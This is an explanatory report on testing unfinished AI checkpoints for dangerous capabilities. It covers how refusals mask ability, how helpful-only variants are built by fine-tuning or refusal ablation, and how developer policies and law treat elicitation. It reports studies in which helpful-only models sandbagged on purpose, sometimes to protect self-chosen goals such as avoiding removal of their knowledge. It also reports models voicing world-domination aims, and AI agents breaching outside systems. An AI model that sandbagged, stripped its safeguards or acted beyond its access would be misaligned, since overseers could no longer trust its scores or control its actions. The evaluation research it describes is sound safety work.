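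Tool use and longer reasoning depend partly on how much text a model can handle at once. Olmo 3 could handle 8,192 tokens until the end of mid-training, and a later stage raised this to 65,536. Before that stage, light tuning on short examples would not let a checkpoint use 30,000 tokens of reasoning or keep track of a long agent task. Developers extend the context at different points in training. Llama 3.1 models got longer contexts before mid-training, Qwen 2.5 and 3 models got them afterwards, and GLM 4.5 got them only after SFT. An evaluator therefore needs to know the training plan as well as how many tokens the checkpoint has seen.

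Agent skills may also need more than a small set of demonstrations. Snell and colleagues caution that tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, as agent tasks do. The model that Qin and colleagues followed made its large gain on SWE-bench in a single stage of pretraining. A forecast made just before that stage would have missed most of the gain unless it accounted for the stage's new data.

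A developer can estimate how high the finished model might score by looking at other models with similar training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) collects results from many post-trained models, estimates the high end of the scores at each level of compute, and checks how stable it is over time. Suppose the best post-trained models with the planned amount of compute score about 60% on the test in the hypothetical case. A developer whose tuned checkpoint scores 41% should prepare protections for a model that scores about 60%, and allow for a higher score if post-training methods are improving quickly. The developer can narrow this range by testing again after the learning rate has fallen, after mid-training, after the extension to longer texts, and several times during RL.

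## Whether helpful-only variants give truer estimates

By the later tests in that schedule, post-training may have taught the model to decline harmful requests. Refusals hide what the model can do, because most graders count them as wrong answers. Developers therefore also test helpful-only variants, which are meant to comply with even harmful requests. On tests that look dangerous, such a variant usually gives a truer estimate than the standard model. Its score can still be too low, since some variants still refuse, and others lose ability or deliberately underperform.

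### How a refusal lowers a score

Suppose a test of hazardous chemistry has 200 questions. The model refuses 80 of them, answers the other 120 and gets 54 right. A grader that counts refusals as wrong answers reports 27%. The arithmetic is simple:

measured score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions answered

If a model answers 60% of the questions and gets 45% of those right, it scores 27% overall when refusals count as wrong. If its refusals are unrelated to what it knows, 45% is the better estimate of its ability. But a model is more likely to refuse the questions that sound most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest.

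Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper limit, in this case 67%. OpenAI used this rule when it tested its GPT-6 Astra model. An upper limit is a cautious basis for a safety decision, but evaluators can learn little about ability from a range as wide as 27% to 67%. Under this rule, a newer model can also score higher than an older one just because it refuses more.

Graders can also confuse refusals with inability. A model without a web browser may respond that it can't carry out a request and then explain how someone else could. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore records the two separately, counting it as a refusal when a model declines without giving a reason but not when it only states that it is unable. The difference is harder to see with an unfinished checkpoint, where the reply "I can't help with that synthesis" may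 be a refusal or may reflect a lack of chemistry knowledge.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an extreme case. After the researchers deleted some of their models' weights, some of the models refused almost all requests involving harmful content, even requests to recognize it or explain why it was harmful. The refusals made it impossible to tell whether these abilities were gone or only hidden, so the researchers wrote the start of the answer themselves and let the model continue.

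On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can get around refusals by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, because the model gives each letter some probability even when it would otherwise refuse. This method doesn't work for written answers and agent tasks, which are closer to what an attacker would want from the model.

### Two ways to make a variant

To make a helpful-only variant, a developer can take a base checkpoint that has had no refusal training and fine-tune a copy on instruction-following demonstrations that contain no refusals. Light elicitation tuning already does most of this, so an evaluator of an unfinished model may have such a variant without intending to make one.

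The other way is to start from a finished model and remove its tendency to refuse. The developer can train the model further, rewarding it for complying, or edit the weights to remove an internal signal that accompanies refusals. The edit is called refusal ablation, or "abliteration", and involves no further training.

A variant made from a base checkpoint has no refusal training to undo, but it lacks the skills that full post-training adds, so testing it reveals less about the finished model. A variant made from the finished model keeps most of those skills, but reversing the refusals may be incomplete or may damage something else. Developers often publish scores without stating which kind they used. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its latest Claude models describes the helpful-only version simply as one that has no safeguards and exists during training.

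### How much the scores differ

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, has published the most systematic comparison. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after removing their refusals. They measured accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, the share of dangerous biology requests that each model complied with, and the quality of its answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. These are some of their results, in percent:

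| Model | Version | Accuracy | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Original | 57 | 2 | 80 |
| | Refusal ablation | 56 | 67 | 81 |
| | Trained to comply | 57 | 58 | 58 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Original | 73 | 0 | 93 |
| | Refusal ablation | 74 | 98 | 92 |
| | Trained to comply | 73 | 73 | 70 |
| Llama, 405 billion | Original | 85 | 3 | 97 |
| | Trained to comply | 85 | 80 | 92 |
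| Qwen, 72 billion | Original | 84 | 21 | 97 |
| | Refusal ablation | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| | Trained to comply | 84 | 92 | 89 |

Compliance rose a lot, but accuracy barely changed. Models rarely refuse WMDP's questions because the questions are harmless, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead of asking for written replies. On a test like this, a helpful-only variant gives no better estimate than the standard model. The variant matters when the test asks for something the standard model would refuse to write.

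Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance. They define the safety gap as the increase in this estimate when the safeguards are removed. For the largest Llama model, the estimate rises from about 0.03 to 0.68. They conclude that the gap widens with model size, and their rounded figures broadly agree, with gaps of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.65 for the three Llama models in the table. Llama-3.3-70B does not fit the trend. Its gap is only about 0.49 because the original model already complied with 18% of the requests.

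The product is a rough measure. It assumes that a model answers dangerous open questions as well as it answers harmless multiple-choice ones, and the researchers accept that this may overstate the danger. A model that always complies but has no knowledge would also score about 0.25 by guessing. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports knowledge, resistance to harmful requests and severity of harm separately because they have different units and none of them determines the others. Separate results suit an unfinished model better because later training will change how often it refuses, and a single product would not show whether a change in the score came from refusals or from knowledge.

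OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows that refusals can completely hide an ability. The released model scored about 0% on a test of long written answers about creating biological threats because it always refused, compared with an expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues also tested a worst-case version, which scored above the experts. They had trained that version to comply, but had also given it further biology training and practice with a web browser, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to removing refusals. They credit most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser.

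The standard model seldom refused on the study's other three main biology tests. It never refused on the computer security tests, so stopping refusals could not help there. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues therefore used a helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in biology. In computer security they used the ordinary o3, which had refused only 0.7% of the time.

In Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns, the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused, so its responses gave no measure of its capability. Anthropic could judge from the helpful-only version that the model was well below the level needed to run such a campaign alone. The helpful-only version of the later Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to measure further progress and used simulated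 people as targets. Removing refusals does not correct flaws like these in the test itself.

### Side effects of training a model to comply

Developers had used helpful-only models for years before anyone examined their behavior closely. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger did so in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-only Fine-tuning* (2026), testing helpful-only versions of three Claude models (Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), a refusal-ablated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and Jinx, a publicly available helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B.

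The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often declined requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. An evaluator who assumed that helpful-only models don't refuse would have counted those refusals as failures, which is the error these variants are supposed to prevent.

Jinx, Sonnet 4 and the ablated Qwen model showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behavior produces bad conduct in unrelated situations. Jinx, the worst of the three, suggested crimes to users, said it wanted world domination and sometimes invented system instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 misbehaved far less often, usually by saying it wanted fewer restrictions so it could help users better. The researchers consider such statements a natural result of training a model not to refuse, but dangerous in a very capable model.

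The most important result for capability tests is about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the standard version. In its written reasoning, the standard model often identified the situation as a test and rejected the set-up, while the helpful-only model put the goal ahead of correct answers. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their standard versions, or less.

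This finding doesn't show that the helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperforms on ordinary chemistry tests, because those tests don't give the model a goal that a high score would interfere with. Underperformance is a greater risk on agent tests, which often assign a goal and let the model read files, where it could find out what will happen if it does well.

Several other problems suggest that training had changed the models' behavior but little else. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given. Most of the models kept complying even when a system prompt told them to refuse harmful requests, although they could follow other system prompts. Most also went along with users who described delusions, possibly because training them not to refuse had also made them less likely to disagree. That could affect tests that require a model to point out a false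 premise.

The Qwen-based models show that removing refusals does not always produce good answers. Qwen's developers train their models not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. According to figures the researchers gave later, the standard Qwen3.5-35B-A3B followed the party's line in 72.5% of its responses to such questions and refused in another 21%. The ablated version never refused, but 96.5% of its responses followed the party's line. Similarly, a model that stops refusing chemistry questions may answer them badly.

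Since companies don't publish how they make their helpful-only models, Khursheed and colleagues could not trace these problems to a cause. They therefore trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and added mathematics problems to preserve general ability. Most of the same problems appeared, and misalignment generally grew as training went on. The amount of misalignment also depended on which model had written the compliant answers. Fine-tuning as such was not the cause, because when the researchers replaced the compliance data with the same amount of harmless data, the models kept refusing and showed no serious misalignment.

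In an earlier study with a different result, Dombrowski and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 harmless responses, many of them refusals, and its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%. The two studies used different models and data, so both results may be right. An evaluator can't assume that tuning a model on harmless examples will either preserve or remove its refusals.

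OpenAI's results also suggest caution about tuning a helpful-only variant further. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the paper's test questions 7% of the time before further tuning. Tuning it on some harmless datasets raised that rate to as much as three times the original level, though the answers stayed coherent. The researchers don't know whether other models would do the same. When OpenAI used RL to reward o3-mini for wrong information or insecure code, the misalignment that followed was strongest in a helpful-only version. An evaluator who trains a helpful-only variant on chemistry may therefore also change how it behaves in other areas.

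### Teaching the variant a consistent character

Khursheed and colleagues suspected that simple training against refusals was too shallow, so they tried to give their models a coherent character instead. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and trained the models on conversations about it and on harmful requests. For a second group of models, they added synthetic documents based on the constitution to the training data.

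Both groups still complied with harmful requests. Compared with the models trained only against refusals, they showed less misalignment, expressed less regret and were better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse. The Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers. To check whether the misalignment had just become harder to trigger, the researchers had the models answer harmful requests first and then asked them about seeking power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed far below that of other helpful-only models.

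The models still often validated delusions, despite training meant to prevent it, and they behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first. They tended to ignore the feelings of users who mentioned a bereavement or a breakup. The Haiku version trained on documents often gave the wrong answer when asked whether its developer had trained it to be harmless or only helpful.

Models trained on the documents also sandbagged more on the arithmetic test than either the standard models or the other helpful-only ones, especially when they had a goal that a high score would threaten. They reasoned openly that completing the task would interfere with that goal. Occasionally, models with no assigned goal invented one, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge, and then did the same.

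This is a bad tradeoff for a capability test, because a model that is unpleasant to talk to can still get an accurate score unless it holds back. The version trained on conversations but not documents looks like the better choice for testing, because it had most of the benefits without the large rise in sandbagging. But these results come from a few models and one kind of arithmetic test, so a developer would have to measure sandbagging again in its own variant. Redwood Research's warning about models that hold back on only a few tasks also applies here.

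### Base models that already refuse

These problems can also arise when starting from a base checkpoint, even though there is no refusal training to reverse. Khursheed and colleagues tuned several open base models only on harmless mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, though nothing in the tuning data had taught them to. Training base models to comply removed the refusals but often caused more misalignment than the same training did in finished models.

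The refusals come from pretraining. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were responding to the harm and not just failing to follow instructions. The researchers counted answers that began with common refusal phrases, so they probably missed some refusals.

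They also found that removing the internal signal that accompanies refusals almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, and that a signal taken from the chat model worked in the base model. Chat training had apparently strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing the signal did not work in the third model, LLaMA 1, so evaluators can't rely on this method for every base checkpoint.

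Newer models may refuse because ChatGPT's refusals have leaked into the web text they train on, but LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. When the researchers strengthened its refusal signal, it often responded that it did not understand the request or could not do it. A grader could easily mistake these "incompetent refusals", as the researchers call them, for a real gap in knowledge.

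The wording around a request also affects how often a base model refuses. Pythia, an older base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them after an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these were incompetent refusals. Human writing contains many assistants who turn down improper requests, and a base model may be continuing that pattern. An evaluator can test for this by changing the chat template or the description of the speaker. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact percentages, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's output.

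Developers may also add refusals to pretraining data on purpose, or filter out text in which someone complies with a harmful request. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studies such measures and treats a higher refusal rate as a possible side effect. It found that models complied with harmless requests more reliably when the measures began earlier. A checkpoint from such a run has had a form of refusal training before post-training starts. Its developer can check the data, but an outside tester may have to infer this from the model's behavior.

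### Ability lost along with the refusals

Removing refusals can lower scores on tests that have nothing to do with harm. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, compared their helpful-only models with the originals on harmful requests, instruction following, graduate-level science and mathematics. Each cell gives the percentage before and after:

| Model | Requests refused | Instructions followed | Science | Mathematics |
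|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89 → 0 | 70.9 → 70.0 | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86 → 0 | 73.2 → 69.9 | 60.3 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 0 | 71.1 → 68.6 | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |

Zhao and Dong describe the loss as minor. That is fair for the 14-billion-parameter model but not for the smallest one, which lost almost 12 points in mathematics. The mathematics test has only 64 problems, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Still, all nine ability scores in the table fell, which would rarely happen by chance. If hazardous chemistry requires the same reasoning, a score from one of these variants would be several points too low.

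The FAR.AI results show how a narrow check can miss such damage. Training the 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply left its multiple-choice accuracy at 73% but lowered the quality of its written answers from 93% to 70%. The loss was usually smaller in larger models. Refusal ablation did much less harm, usually leaving quality within two points of the original. Tuning on the larger harmless dataset lowered the 72-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions from 63% to 54%.

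Helpful-only training can leave a model's capabilities intact, however. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss only to comply, it refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used the RL software with which OpenAI builds its reasoning models, so other evaluators may not do as well.

Most of this evidence comes from finished models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's shorter account of its work, warns that the software is designed for chat models and may need changes before it works on base models. An unfinished checkpoint has less post-training to damage, but the tuning has to teach it how to answer. It may therefore be harder to tell whether the variant was badly made or the model lacks the ability.

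### Checking a variant's score

An evaluator should first check the refusal rate on the test itself. Jinx refused none of the 100 harmful requests that Zhao and Dong gave it, yet Khursheed and colleagues found that it still refused some questions about Chinese politics. A rate near zero on a general list of harmful requests therefore doesn't guarantee a similar rate on questions about virology or malware. The count should include incompetent refusals, so someone has to read a sample of the "I don't know" answers.

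The evaluator needs a harmless benchmark that requires the same skills as the hazardous one, in the same format. For a hazardous chemistry test with written answers, this could be an ordinary chemistry test with written answers, but not multiple-choice trivia. A variant that does worse than the original model on the harmless test has probably lost some of its ability on the hazardous one too.

Comparing several variants helps because different methods tend to fail in different ways. Suppose an evaluator makes three copies of an unfinished checkpoint. All three get the same light tuning on harmless instructions. Copy B also gets training to comply, and copy C has its refusal signal removed. These results are invented:

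| Copy | Refused on the hazardous test | Harmless chemistry | Hazardous chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmless tuning only | 40% | 62% | 30% |
| B: also trained to comply | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| C: refusal signal removed | 3% | 61% | 48% |

Copy A scored 30% on hazardous chemistry, well below the others, but it answered only 60% of the questions, so its accuracy on those was 30 / 0.6, or 50%. Copy B hardly refuses but has lost ability. If it lost the same proportion on both tests, its score without the damage would be 44 × 62 / 55, or about 50%. Copy C needs almost no correction, and its estimate is 49%. The three estimates agree, so 50% is a reasonable figure, and copy A's raw score alone would have been badly misleading.

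If copy C had scored 30% with the same refusal rate and the same harmless score, the evaluator would have to find out why. Its answers might be incoherent on dangerous subjects only, or copy A might have refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong. The evaluator couldn't tell which from the corrections, because they assume that refusals and lost ability are spread evenly over the questions. Even when the estimates agree, they could all be too low, because all three copies come from the same checkpoint and share the same harmless tuning, and a fault in either would lower every score.

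To check separately for sandbagging, the evaluator can give the variant an easy, harmless test twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a document that gives it a reason to do badly. If the score is much lower with the document, the evaluator should remove any mention of consequences from the real test and fine-tune a copy of the variant on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps.

Reading the transcripts can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of Anthropic's system card for that model, quotes a description of one such check. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model then graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, and low helpfulness, and for signs that the model had considered any of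 these. The method requires few resources and works on any checkpoint that writes out its reasoning, but it can't detect a model that holds back without leaving any sign in what it writes.

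## What developers and rules require, and what developers report

Developers wrote most of the rules for testing unfinished models, so how carefully a model is checked depends mostly on its developer. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers say in these policies that they intend to bring out a model's full capabilities, and they set out when they will test, which can include during training. Anthropic's first policy went further and dealt directly with partly trained models.

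### Anthropic's first rule

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023), the company promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute that a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. If a better method halves the compute needed to reach the same loss, a run that uses it has twice the effective compute. (Anthropic called the tests during a run "mid-training evaluations", but it meant any point partway through training, not the late stage now known as mid-training.)

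If a model's size and training methods stay fixed, the compute rule's fourfold interval means that the last required test could fall only a quarter of the way through pretraining. Anthropic therefore set its warning thresholds below the level of ability it was worried about, aiming for a gap equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 60 units of effective compute, so the alarm goes off at 10. A checkpoint at 9.9 units passes the test, and the next test comes at about 40 units. The remaining factor of 1.5 before 60 lets training continue while evaluators work.

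But this margin is safe only if the tests are accurate. Suppose poor tuning makes a checkpoint look as if it had half its real effective compute. A checkpoint at 19 units would then look like one at 9.5 and pass, and the next test would come at 76 units, after the ability has appeared. Any underestimate larger than a factor of 1.5 could cause the same failure. The UK AI Security Institute cites gains from better elicitation well above that factor, so such an error is plausible.

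Anthropic recognized part of this problem, noting that a partly trained model might do badly because it had not yet gone through slow or expensive fine-tuning, or because performance might not rise steadily with compute during a run. It therefore committed to fine-tune such models before testing them, which amounts to light elicitation tuning. It also considered adjusting task difficulty to allow for a checkpoint's limits, and thought it might switch to full fine-tuning for more dangerous models.

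The policy also set something close to a tuning budget. Anthropic's third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. A model qualified if it already had these abilities or could gain them through post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. For a $100 million run, that would allow up to $1 million, around the bottom of the seven-figure range that Wallace and colleagues later assumed for an attacker's budget.

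Anthropic thought an attacker could almost certainly remove refusal training within the 1% limit, so refusals did not affect a model's level. The level also applied if the model was dangerous at any stage of training, including between pretraining and safety training. A developer following this rule could not dismiss a worrying base checkpoint by arguing that the finished model would refuse.

The most detailed instructions covered tests of autonomy, where an agent had to complete tasks such as setting up a fake copy of a web service. Evaluators were to train the model in general computer use, on tasks similar but not identical to the test tasks, and for helpfulness, so that it would not refuse. They could spend about $1,000 on each attempt. Someone then had to read the transcripts and look for spurious failures, such as an agent that gave up early.

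Anthropic counted a task as passed if one attempt in ten succeeded, because it expected that anyone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. This is a sensible precaution, but ten attempts are few enough that a model with exactly a 10% success rate would fail all of them about a third of the time. Anthropic allowed for some error by setting the alarm threshold at half of the tasks.

Anthropic promised to pause training if an alarm went off before the necessary protections were ready. If it discovered after a model's release that under-elicitation had caused its tests to miss an ability, it would stop offering the model to new customers and review how existing customers were using it.

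### How Anthropic loosened the rule

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy. It published a list of shortfalls in October 2024, which it keeps on the web page that tracks changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The most recent round of tests at the time had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold gap.

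The missing techniques matter far more than the three days, because written reasoning takes little effort to add and can greatly improve performance on hard problems. Anthropic said that an internal report had disclosed the gaps and that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Its account gave no figures, so readers cannot use it to check the claim about risk.

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month and changed the triggers for testing. The new triggers remained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 2.2* (2025), which started testing with a quick preliminary check. A model then needed full testing if it showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute over the last fully tested model on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The staff member in charge of the policy could order full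 testing at other times.

These triggers no longer mentioned tests partway through a run. Anthropic still planned to track effective compute during pretraining. If it had a model that required stronger security than it could yet provide, it would pause any training run that reached that model's effective compute. The company could make that comparison by tracking general performance, without testing the checkpoint for the dangerous ability.

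For full testing, Section 3.2 of this version required Anthropic to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to estimate what a realistic attacker could do. Because attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, Anthropic promised to test models without harmlessness training or other safety mechanisms that could hide an ability. At minimum, it would do basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and low refusal rates.

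That minimum is a fair description of light elicitation tuning, but "basic" is vague. In the invented sweep described earlier, the model scored 30% after tuning on 10 examples and 41% after tuning on 1,000. If the safety threshold were 35%, a developer could tune on 10 examples, call it basic fine-tuning and declare the model safe.

Anthropic dropped the 1% elicitation budget and the sixfold gap that were in its first policy. In their place it promised to match the efforts of likely attackers and to make informal forecasts of how further training and research would change the results. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026) that specific methods can go out of date and that nobody can yet calculate the right gap with confidence. It also says that testing every three months had pushed teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

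Those are good reasons, since forecasts of when an ability will appear are still uncertain and a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But a precise rule let Anthropic say exactly where it had fallen short. Outsiders would find it much harder to prove that a company had failed to match the efforts of likely attackers.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect from July 8, no longer includes a compute trigger for tests, or a promise to fine-tune models for testing or to test versions without refusal training. Anthropic may well continue all of these practices.

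Anthropic's main commitment is now to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must present evidence about the abilities of the models it covers, including evaluation results. It must cover all publicly released models, as well as models used inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks in certain areas than the models in earlier reports. It does not have to cover a checkpoint that exists only as a step in a training run, though Anthropic may choose to include one.

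Under Anthropic's older approach, a high test result could force the company to pay for expensive protections or to pause. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The same incentive would favor weak elicitation, including weak tuning. Now that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, it has less to lose by reporting a high score, but it has also lost a strong reason to act on one. Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first and became more positive, partly because they prefer honesty about limits to promises that a company won't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

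An outside party reviews about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The policy no longer contains a procedure for tuning, so the review could find full compliance even if the tuning behind a capability test had been poor.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties testing to deployment instead of compute. OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release, as well as agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only its own staff will use them. The framework covers earlier checkpoints only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

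This is circular, because OpenAI has to estimate a checkpoint's abilities to decide whether to test them. Raw scores are a poor basis for that estimate, since they can stay flat while tuned scores rise. Even a small test with light tuning on every checkpoint would give the forecasters better evidence.

OpenAI requires suitable security during development, and other safeguards before release, for a model that reaches the capability level it calls High. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never intends to release it. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. It can keep that promise only if it learns during training that a model has reached the Critical level.

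OpenAI's rules for elicitation are stricter than its rules for timing. The tested version must have a negligible rate of safety refusals on the capability tests themselves. This is a better standard than a low refusal rate on a general list of harmful requests. OpenAI also uses its highest-capability settings and the best available tools for running the model. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because elicitation methods keep improving.

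OpenAI decides whether to fine-tune based on the access that attackers are likely to have, and gives the release of weights as an example of when to do it. That explains why Wallace and colleagues tuned gpt-oss so thoroughly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took theft into account and required some fine-tuning for every model that underwent full testing. Anthropic's rule is safer for a checkpoint on the developer's own servers, because the checkpoint may need tuning before it can be tested at all, and anyone who stole the weights could tune them too.

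In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, having concluded that its upcoming Astra model may have reached the Critical threshold in computer security. It also began requiring close monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more compute. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold.

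These events strengthen the case for testing checkpoints during training. A model that can attack outside systems is dangerous as soon as someone connects it to tools, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios also reports that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations.

By November, OpenAI had divided development into three stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, in which OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments, a second stage in which its own staff use them, and a third in which it releases them to others. A model must pass a safety review before it can move to the next stage. Reviewers ask whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so they need a sound estimate of those capabilities before the model leaves the research stage. But a review between stages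 can come after months of training, so it doesn't replace regular tests during the research stage.

Google DeepMind once had a schedule much like Anthropic's. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. With intervals that wide, a company needs an even larger gap between the alarm level and the dangerous level, or more accurate tests.

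### What the law adds

Williams and Freund note that company policies like these served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU's rules are the most specific about elicitation. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out the details for developers of the most capable models. Companies can voluntarily sign the code as a way to show that they comply with the Act.

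In Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which can include fine-tuning, to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could manage, and it must also match how people are expected to use the model, for instance by giving it similar tools. The misuser requirement is close to the attacker-based rule for setting a tuning budget, and it likewise leaves the number of examples and the amount of compute to the developer.

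For unfinished models, though, the code allows lighter tests that need not meet the standards of the appendix. Signatories run these at chosen points during development, which they can define by training compute, time or stage. A developer could therefore run an automated benchmark on a raw checkpoint and leave proper elicitation to the full assessment. This keeps the burden low, but under-elicitation is likely to be worst on raw checkpoints, so a low score is weak evidence that a full assessment can wait.

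The companies have responded with separate documents about their legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to California's law and the EU code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has its own compliance framework. It has also argued that the law should forbid companies to lie about whether they follow their frameworks, and that transparency standards should stay flexible enough to change with best practice. A ban on lying would do little to ensure a particular kind of tuning unless a framework promised it.

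### What system cards report

Developers usually publish the results of these tests in a system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, some with ordinary safety training and some helpful-only. The transcript check described earlier drew on both kinds. Testing several snapshots is good practice because a fault in one is then less likely to hide an ability.

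Readers would learn more from a score for each snapshot than from one overall figure. If a developer reports only the best result, readers cannot see whether one snapshot did much better than the rest, which could mean that most of the variants were badly tuned. One damaged variant can lower the estimate if the developer reports an average.

The word "snapshot" can also be misleading, because a snapshot may come from late in post-training, when the model already follows instructions and uses tools. Testing such a snapshot is very different from testing a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. Unless the developer reports how much training each snapshot had received, readers cannot tell how early the developer would have noticed a dangerous ability.

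Companies also handle refusals differently. OpenAI's upper limit for GPT-6 Astra counts refusals as correct answers, while some of Anthropic's scores come from helpful-only variants. A reader who compared these figures could easily mistake a difference in refusals for a difference in skill.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study is still the fullest public account of tuning a model for a safety test. Developers seldom describe their tuning in as much detail for models they keep on their own servers.

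### The o1 checkpoint

OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in December 2024. For the system card, OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests, which cover catastrophic risks, on a near-final checkpoint that outside testers also used. It ran several other safety tests on the released version.

OpenAI said the later changes had improved how well the model followed instructions and answer formats. It described them as small post-training improvements to the same base model and concluded that the earlier results still applied. This argument is reasonable if the question is what o1 knew, since a little practice with formats teaches a model hardly any biology.

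But a test measures knowledge through the model's answers, and an under-elicited model follows instructions and formats badly. The near-final version could therefore have scored lower than the released one even if both had the same knowledge. Such effects vary widely in size. In cases described earlier, a looser format barely changed one base model's programming score but greatly changed another model's score on software repairs. A near-final checkpoint had already had most of its post-training, so the effect on o1 was probably on the smaller side, but OpenAI's explanation did not include a measurement.

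The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the objection in the title of his review, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. People read a system card to learn about the model they can use, but the most important risk results in this one came from another version. OpenAI could have answered much of the objection by rerunning its automated tests on the released model. It could also have counted how many of the near-final version's failures came from formatting or misread instructions.

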